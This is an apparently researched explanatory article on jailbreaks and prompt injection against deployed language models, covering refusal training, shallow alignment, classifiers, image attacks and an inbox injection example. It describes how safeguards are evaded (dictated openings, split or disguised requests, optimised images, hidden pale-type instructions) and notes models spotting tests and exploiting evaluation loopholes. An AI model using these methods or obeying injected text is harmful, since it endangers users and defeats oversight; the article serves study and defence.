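# Security and ethical alignment concerns in widely deployed language models

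## What is deployed, and who might misuse it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on text that answers by predicting the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. The model takes the text so far, gives a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and begins again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, after an input $x_{1:n}$ of $n$ tokens, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

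$$p(y \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of attacks on language models, build their account of an attack on this formula. Every factor depends on the text that came before, and the user writes much of that text. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input, so a photograph or a screenshot can steer the answer as well. (Jin and colleagues use the name more loosely and count the image generator DALL-E among VLMs.)

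Training on raw text does not reliably teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so developers train it further. Ethical alignment means training a model so that its answers follow certain norms, including refusal of harmful requests. Jin and colleagues describe the aim as adherence to "ethical guidelines", which does not specify whose. In practice the developer chooses them, so a model can be well aligned in this sense even if many of its users dispute the norms.

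Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A jailbreak is an input, or series of inputs, that gets past a model's safeguards. Misuse is a person's use of a model to cause harm, as distinct from harm the model causes without such intent. Some jailbreaks involve no misuse, such as when a student gets a chatbot to swear and nobody is hurt. Misuse also may not require a jailbreak. For example, a swindler may only need to ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, because nothing in the request looks wrong.

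### How widely people and institutions use these models

ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a press briefing of 2 December 2026 reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at 100 million in late 2023 and 700 million in August 2025, so the audience has grown about twelvefold in three years. It had already reached 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so either growth has since slowed or OpenAI rounds its numbers. These are all the company's own counts, and they cover one product. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, also finds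 that AI use is very uneven, with more than half the population using it in some countries but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

About a quarter of American firms use AI. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used it in the previous two weeks. In the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share that had ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share at 24.6% for the period ending 4 October 2026.

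Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the survey question behind this series has changed twice. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and far fewer firms said yes. Since 19 October 2026, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", a name change that follows an executive order. The first two results under the new name, 24.2% and 25.0%, show no jump.

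The share of firms using AI is a poor guide to how many people work with it, since most firms are small. Willison charts AI use at about 40% among firms with 250 or more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports 18% of firms for the winter of 2025–26, but 32% after weighting by employment. Surveys of individuals give a higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites about 41% for work-related use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in November 2025. The Census question also covers more than language models. Until the latest rewording, its examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm could answer yes even if no one there used a chatbot.

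US federal agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases in their yearly inventories for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 in 2024, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%. The news site FedScoop puts the final 2024 total at 2,133 and the 2023 total at roughly 700. Since 3,611 is 69% above 2,133, the lower growth rate looks more accurate, and 1,757 was probably an earlier count.

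Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts only 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases as deployed or piloted. FedScoop reports that roughly 9% had already been retired. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. The best figures for generative AI alone are older. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found 32 such use cases at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, about a quarter of all the AI uses those agencies listed. Most were for internal work such as drafting, summarising and finding information.

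### From jailbroken phones to jailbroken models

An administrator of a Unix-like operating system can confine a program to one part of the file system, in what programmers call a jail. The word "jailbreak" may have begun with tools for escaping it. The word then took its modern sense from iPhone owners, who removed Apple's restrictions to install software the company had not approved. Owners of games consoles did the same. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, in which a user gains rights over a machine that its maker or administrator had reserved. Jin and colleagues trace the language-model sense of the word to this earlier usage.

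Jailbreaking a language model resembles jailbreaking an iPhone in motive, since in each case a user wants something that the maker has decided to withhold. The mechanisms differ, however. The iPhone's code contains an explicit check that permits or forbids an action, and a jailbreak exploits a bug in it. Once Apple finds the bug, an update can fix it. A language model's refusal is a learned tendency rather than an explicit check. It depends on which tokens are probable after a given text, so the attacker looks for text that makes the forbidden answer more probable. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but either step usually lowers the attacker's odds without bringing them to zero. The same input may also succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

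Jailbreaking a phone gives its owner control of the whole device until an update closes the hole. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot on a company's servers gets only answers, usually for the length of one conversation, and the company can read the logs and close the account. The phone sense of "jailbreak" fits open-weight models better, because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters. The user controls the machine and can change the model itself instead of relying on prompts. Chen and colleagues remark that such releases leave hardening to whoever deploys the model next.

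### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and malfunction

Suppose a language model can access someone's email account. The owner might use it to write fraudulent messages to strangers. A stranger might send the owner an email with hidden instructions, and the model might follow them and forward private emails to an outside address. Or the owner might ask the model to tidy up, and it might delete a year of emails.

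The fraud is misuse, which is the main subject here. The concealed message is prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material the model reads so that the model acts against its user or operator. This matters wherever models read web pages, documents or mail that outsiders can write. The lost correspondence is a malfunction without malicious intent, included only to distinguish it from the others.

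These distinctions determine whom a safeguard must stop. A customer who misuses a model has reason to hide the purpose of a request and may leave if the checks become tiresome, whereas a customer targeted by prompt injection wants the protection to work. Identity checks and account bans can deter a fraudster, but they do not protect an honest customer who asks a model to summarise a web page containing malicious instructions.

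Published taxonomies divide the risks slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on labour markets. Chen and colleagues, who selected 200 studies from 1,986 records, treat misuse as a separate class and divide it into deliberate harmful content, deception, and attacks on security and privacy.

### Who the adversarial users are

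An adversarial user deliberately tries to obtain what the safeguards are meant to withhold. Classifying these users by skill, money and aim distinguishes them better than ranking them on a single scale of dangerousness. The types below are rough, and one person can move between them.

| Type | Skill | Money | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curious | Anything from none to expert | Little | To see whether it works, or to show that it does |
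| Petty criminal | Low | Little | Quick profit from scams, fraud or blackmail |
| Lone attacker | Often low in the field that matters | Little | Injury to particular people or to the public |
| Organised group | Some specialists | Enough for staff, accounts and time | Large-scale profit, or political violence |
| State | High | Ample | Espionage, sabotage or influence |

The evidence for these types is uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, though systematic data on how common or severe it is remain limited. They also report that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. That finding rests on security analyses by AI companies, which can observe only activity on their own services and so miss attackers who run open-weight models on private hardware.

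A safeguard that takes a day's work to break will deter most petty criminals but hardly delay a state. States, however, already employ experts and can build or adapt their own models, so they may gain little from breaking a safeguard. Lone attackers are the difficult case, because they lack knowledgeable colleagues and a model could provide similar help. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The test results were only weak evidence that the models would provide such help, but the companies judged them enough to act on because of the kind of weapon involved.

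A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain (each study sets its own threshold). Once an expert has written one, someone with no skill can copy it. The skill of the best attacker willing to share or sell a jailbreak therefore matters more than the skill of the person using it.

### Why wider deployment raises the stakes

In a widely used product, even rare misuse can involve many people. If one ChatGPT user in a million tried to do serious harm in a given week, that would be about 1,200 people. The proportion is hypothetical, and nobody has a good figure for the real one. Many firms also build their products on the same few models, so a jailbreak that works against one model may work in every product that relies on it.

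The models have meanwhile become more useful to everyone, including malicious users. When a model fails to refuse a harmful request, its answer does little harm if it is too vague or inaccurate to help anybody, so these failures become more harmful as answers improve.

The last change is in what a model can access. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run continuously and act without being prompted. According to Mediasat, a dot monitors connected email and calendars and browses the web on its own cloud computer. With permission, it signs in to accounts using stored passwords, and it can pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment. A malicious user could ask such an agent to carry out steps that an older chatbot could only describe. Honest users are at risk too, because an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection could now reach their passwords and private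 email.

### Whether researchers should publish jailbreaks

Researchers who look for jailbreaks argue that developers can fix only the weaknesses they know about, and that it is better to hear of one from a researcher than from a victim. Developers' own tests before release will not catch everything, and Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected. Jailbreak research has also contributed to defences, and Jin and colleagues catalogue six families of defences for language models alongside the attacks.

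However, a published jailbreak can be ready to use. Exploiting a flaw in a phone usually takes code and the right device, whereas many jailbreaks are passages of ordinary language that anyone can paste into a chat window. Publication therefore most helps the least skilled attackers, who could not have found the method themselves. Even a survey saves attackers time. Jin and colleagues, for example, maintain a public website and a list of papers, sorted by method, that criminals can also read.

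Defenders of publication reply that attackers do not wait for research papers. Users were trading jailbreaks online within months of ChatGPT's release. Researchers can also limit the damage by warning the developer first, allowing time for a fix, and then describing the type of attack and its success rate without including text that works. Security researchers have long handled flaws in ordinary software in much the same way.

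The reply is persuasive for a model on a company's own servers, because the company can update it for every user at once. It is weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, and for cases where a repair blocks one wording but not similar ones. In those cases the general finding still helps defenders choose what to build and release, but a working input mostly helps people who want to misuse the model.

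## How safeguards work and why determined users get past them

A commercial chatbot usually has several safeguards, so how much a repair achieves depends on which one the developer repairs. Bengio and colleagues call the combination defence-in-depth. Companies differ in which safeguards they install and how much they disclose about them, so this section describes a typical system rather than any particular company's.

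### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks a chatbot directly how to make a nerve agent. The request first reaches an input classifier. A classifier is a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful, and this one should block such a direct request before the main model responds. The classifier does worse when the user scatters the request in fragments through a long, dull document, because nothing harmful appears until the main model puts the fragments together.

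If the input classifier lets the request through, the next safeguard is the main model's trained tendency to refuse. The main model is normally the largest in the system, and so the best at interpreting garbled messages. Filters are usually smaller, to save money, so an attacker can look for a disguise that the main model can decode but the filter cannot. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) concludes that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

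An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence. Instructions for making a nerve agent look much the same whatever prompt produced them, so this layer can catch new jailbreaks. It is weaker against disguised answers. If the user has persuaded the model to write in code words, for example, a classifier that receives only the answer may not flag it.

Monitoring covers whole conversations, or an account's history over weeks. Someone who triggers the classifiers thirty times in an evening stands out, even if every attempt failed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggests investigating such users and updating the classifiers if the users have found a weakness. Monitoring is less likely to catch a patient user who asks for little at a time or spreads the questions over several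 accounts.

Finally, the company can suspend or close the account. It cannot take back answers the user already has, and the user may open another account or go to a competitor. Enforcement can also affect legitimate users, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it may hinder useful safety research. With an open-weight model, there may be no account to close, and the user can run the model without the filters.

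Adversarial users keep an attack that passes one filter and vary it until it passes the next, so layers of safeguards fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If three layers each missed one attack in ten independently, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Against these users, the proportion is higher.

### What refusal training optimises

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations with good answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback follows. The model answers a stock of prompts, a second model trained on human ratings scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective is

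$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from the training prompts $D$, and $y$ is an answer. The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score. The model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original, frozen before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and is zero if they have not moved. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that gets high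 scores only because the scorer is imperfect.

If training could set the answers to each prompt separately, the best solution would be

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a refusal against a harmful answer by $e^{(r_{\text{refuse}}-r_{\text{harm}})/\beta}$. Take invented numbers: the original model complies with a request 99 times in 100, and the refusal scores higher by $10\beta$. The factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the odds go from 99 to 1 against refusing to about 222 to 1 in favour. That is a huge change, yet the model still complies four or five times in a thousand, which matters if a user can resend the request automatically.

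Both averages run over $D$, so a prompt that never occurs in $D$ contributes nothing to the objective. Two models that behave identically on every training prompt get the same score, even if one refuses a disguised request for a weapon and the other answers it. Refusals usually carry over to new wordings, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, but the objective does not measure how far. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that even a perfect learning signal does not ensure good behaviour in every unseen context.

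Developers can add known jailbreaks to the training data $D$, a method called adversarial training. This helps, but they can only train against jailbreaks they have examples of, and attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

Refusal training also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and only makes the model less likely to express it. A developer can instead filter such material out of the original training text, or try to suppress it afterwards with "unlearning" algorithms. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and unlearning has so far been hard to make robust.

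### Where trained refusals give way

The reward has to combine helpfulness and safety into one number, and the two can conflict. Wei and colleagues called this competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing means breaking an innocent-looking instruction. Some attacks dictate how the answer must open, and others forbid the usual language of refusal. These attacks stopped working when Wei and colleagues replaced the dictated opening with a neutral greeting or reversed the rules about language, which is good evidence that they had worked because of the conflict and not just because the prompts were unusual.

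They called the second cause mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an obscure encoding without having learned to refuse it. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are also more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data, many of them spoken mainly in the Global South. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper, explores the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training.

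In 2023 Wei and colleagues tried attacks of both kinds on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses). Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whatever its quality, so the result shows that the models failed to refuse, not that their answers were useful. Bengio and colleagues report that many current models resist most of the older methods, though new ones keep appearing. Wei and colleagues had predicted that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because size does not reconcile competing objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covers.

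Another weakness comes from the answers $y$, which the model itself produces during reinforcement learning. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal rested largely on the first few words. They compared safety-trained versions of two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, with the untrained originals. At each position $k$ in a harmful answer they computed

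$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the untrained one would.

Two further experiments support this reading. When Qi and colleagues made a Llama model without safety training begin its answers with an apology and a refusal, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they gave safety-trained models the opening of a harmful answer, their share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Shallow refusal also makes open-weight models easy to retrain. Six small updates on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack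 obtains the forbidden output) from 1.5% to 87.9%. These updates changed the opening tokens most.

Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training procedure. People who write example answers do not start explaining how to commit a crime and then switch to a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning contains no such recoveries. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in how to recover from one.

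Later work has mostly confirmed the diagnosis. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness of safety training to how models write: they produce one token at a time and tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. This suggests that attacks could exploit more than the opening of a response. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow.

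One repair is to train a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. Qi and colleagues found that this often made the model more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged training with ordinary direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate scoring model. Staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually worn off, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0.

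*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activity continues to differ between harmful and harmless text deep into an answer. The difference becomes easy to detect when software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Safeguards may therefore fail less because the model cannot detect harmful text than because it does not act on what it detects once an answer has begun.

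*ShallowDefend* has the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies, which spreads the effect of training over the assessment instead of a few opening words. Training also made the reply itself more resistant, but overwriting the decision still changed how safe the reply was, so attackers still have reason to target the decision. It is hard to tell how far such repairs have reached the leading commercial models, because the comparison that Qi and colleagues made requires token probabilities from the model before and after training, and outsiders can seldom get both for a closed model.

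### What better training cannot supply

A language model's answer depends on the text it receives. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same text, every possible answer has the same probability for both, so the model refuses toxicologists at the same rate as poisoners.

Dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, are difficult because the text does not reliably show who is asking or why. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans for responding to a biological attack, which a public health official and a terrorist might both ask. A stated profession helps only while lying about it is not worth the trouble. If a model answers everyone who claims to be a doctor, malicious users will claim to be doctors. More training cannot supply the missing information, but a company can check identities and give vetted customers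 wider access.

Purpose matters just as much when the user supplies the harmful material. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model without safety training write 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, including hate, violence and self-harm. They attached each passage to nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending a text, and gave every combination to nine models. OpenAI's moderation classifier then labelled the answers, and its labels matched human judgement about 80% of the time.

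Models asked to translate a harmful passage gave a harmful answer 51% of the time on average, and those asked to summarise one did so 40% of the time. The rate was much lower for tasks that used the passage only as a topic for new writing, at 7% for one of them. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate was 35.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It was 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and only 4.3% for Llama 3, so newer models were not reliably stricter. Telling a model to check the material for safety first substantially reduced harmful answers. Separate filters missed more harmful passages when Chu and colleagues mixed them into longer harmless text, and detection rates for four of the filters fell by at least 25 percentage points.

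Chu and colleagues measure the models against human translators, whose professional code requires them to refuse material that could harm the public. That standard is open to dispute, because a content moderator, a historian or a police officer may need an accurate translation of an extremist pamphlet, which would also be labelled "harmful". The user already has the original, so translating it mostly makes the same content available to more readers. Extending a harmful text can add something new, and the average for that task was 27%. The 51% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often models do wrong, but it is better evidence that refusal training makes models respond more to the requested task than to the material supplied with it.

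Users can get past even a model that inspects its material carefully by splitting a harmful project into parts. Bengio and colleagues list this among the established ways around safeguards. The project may consist largely of questions that students, mechanics and laboratory technicians ask every day, and that a model should answer honestly. A model that received all the questions together might recognise the project, but the user can start a new conversation for each one, or put them to different companies' models so that no company's monitoring covers the whole project.

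Splitting a harmful project into separate questions helps an attacker only to a limited extent. The attacker has to know which questions to ask and how to combine the answers, and a beginner may not. Some projects also include a step that looks dangerous however it is phrased, and a safeguard can catch that step.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers filter inputs and outputs on a narrow set of subjects, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues designed them particularly to stop universal jailbreaks (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed, reliable help with many consecutive steps. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.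 Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and Sharma and colleagues offer their own version of this calculation only as an illustration.

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language. It permits some content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbids other content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes many requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden. Software then translates and paraphrases them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the developers train the classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, they can change the rules and generate fresh examples.

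After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users read an answer as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a deliberately strict prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

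On a sample of the participants' prompts, a model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer about 16% of the time and a safety-trained model about 14%, so refusal training added little against people who were trying hard. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the 16% is low because participants had reworded the questions so heavily to get past the filters that the answers were often no longer harmful.

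Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to guard against chemical weapons misuse. Adding the classifiers to a model with refusal training reduced the success rate of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Those jailbreaks had already worked on a model without safety training, so 86% is not a typical attacker's success rate. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computation rose by 23.7%.

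In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have had to judge the chemistry alone. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test, but could update them during a real attack.

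Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers broke a request into harmless-looking segments for the model to reassemble, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the prompt. Two attacks that used disguises also weakened the model, reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those two scores worried Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that weaken the model less.

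Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. They note that OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage picks out sensitive topics, while theirs looks for signs of a jailbreak.

In the final design the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the main model's internal activity as its input. At token $t$ it estimates the probability of harm as

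$$p_t=\sigma\big(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\big)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of numbers that the model has already computed at that token, $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a medium-sized open model, such a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Each of the probe's training examples has a single label for the whole exchange, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe rated most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. When the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.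 The mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes it harder to get past both with one disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Added computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
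|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly adds less compute than the earlier one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the addition at about 1%, which roughly agrees with 3.5% of the earlier 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but this compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 study. Compared with the older pair in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

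The gain in robustness is less certain than the cost saving. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours of work. At the older pair's rate, their 198,000 queries would be expected to produce between three and four. If flaws turn up at random at a steady rate, a system no more robust than the older pair would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence of improvement over the cascade is weaker still, because the expected number at the cascade's rate is below two.

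No participant found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. The cascade had also passed this test before expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system's result therefore warrants caution until comparable experts have put similar effort into breaking it. These classifiers also offer little protection outside the subjects they cover, for example against fraud.

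## What images, documents and tools add to the risk

The safeguards described so far deal mainly with text that users type. Many deployed models also take in photographs, screenshots, web pages and emails, and some can take actions based on them. Any of these inputs can contain an attack, and the attacker may be someone other than the user.

### How an image reaches the language model

Developers commonly build a VLM by joining a vision model to an existing language model. The vision model divides the picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers that describes what is in it. A small network called the connector converts these vectors into the kind that the language model uses for tokens. The language model receives the converted vectors alongside the text, so both the picture and the text affect the probability of every token in its answer.

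Each typed token is converted to one of at most a few hundred thousand fixed vectors, whereas an image vector can take almost any value. A picture can therefore put the language model into states that no typed sentence would produce. Refusal training on typed requests does not cover those states, and it may not cover a photograph of a handwritten request either. An input classifier that reads only text will miss the photograph.

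Building the VLM can also damage the language model's learned refusals, because developers usually retrain the language model together with the connector. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) note in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that this retraining can accidentally remove safety training.

### Images optimised to break safeguards

The simplest image attack puts readable words in a picture. A more technical one has a computer adjust the pixels until the picture makes harmful answers probable, even if it means nothing to a person. Schaeffer and colleagues studied the pixel method on more than 40 open-weight VLMs, 18 of which they released themselves. They collected harmful requests $q_j$ with helpful answers $r_j$, and looked for a single image $I$ that minimised

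$$\mathcal{L}(I)=-\sum_{M}\sum_{j}\log p_M(r_j\mid q_j,I)$$

where $M$ runs over the VLMs under attack. The value falls as the harmful answers become more probable. At each step they calculated how a small change to every pixel would affect $\mathcal{L}$, changed the pixels accordingly and repeated the calculation. The models' own parameters stayed fixed.

Researchers optimised images to attack 30 vision-language models (VLMs), one at a time. The attacks succeeded against all 30 in fewer than 500 steps each, whether or not the language model inside had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other VLM, even one that shared the same vision model or language model. An image optimised against eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but on no others.

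The attack images worked better on close relatives of the attacked model. Claude 3 Opus graded the answers for how harmful and helpful they were, and the attacked model scored about 87.5%. Three vision-language models that started out identical but were trained on extra data scored between 40% and 60%, up from about 15% without the attack. In another test, the image lost most of its effect on the same model after the model was trained for two more passes through the data. An image optimised against eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as one optimised against the target itself, except when the target's connector had gone through a separate first stage of training.

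These failures matter because the method requires the model's parameters, which outsiders do not have for a closed model. An attacker would have to make the image on open-weight models and hope it also worked on the closed one. Text attacks made this way worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard in 2023, although later researchers disputed how well such attacks carry over. Image attacks looked much less promising in 2024, because an outsider is unlikely to have eight models closely related to a commercial one to practise on.

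Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may fail to transfer between models because images offer too much freedom. An attack of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible forms, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$, so the search can find a picture that exploits quirks of only the attacked models. This is a conjecture, and they do not claim that transferable images are impossible. They tested only open-weight VLMs and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. The result should not reassure anyone who deploys an open-weight VLM, because direct attacks succeeded against every one they tried.

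*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition run by Gray Swan, an American AI security company. In eight scenarios, the model operated a website from screenshots, and participants placed prompt injections as readable text in spots that an outsider might control, such as adverts and sidebars. These attempts succeeded 3.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% in scenarios where the model received text from tools. The two averages cover different sets of models, because three of the 13 could not take images.

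Comparisons within one model are more useful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 16.2% of the time with screenshots and 8.9% with text from tools, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed 1.1% and 0.6% of the time. Most other models failed more often with text than with screenshots. The gap between the two developers is far larger than the gap between images and text. The screenshot and text tasks also differed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the image itself.

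### Prompt injection in an inbox

Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails and put the most important first. The three emails are a colleague's request for a report by Friday, a dentist's appointment confirmation and a shop's newsletter. The newsletter ends with an instruction, in pale type, for any AI assistant to treat the shop's sale as the most important item. The assistant follows it and puts the sale at the top of the summary.

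Nothing is broken in the ordinary sense. The software around the model joined the developer's instructions $s$, the owner's request $u$ and the emails $d_1,d_2,d_3$ into one sequence, and the model calculated

$$p(y\mid s,u,d_1,d_2,d_3)$$

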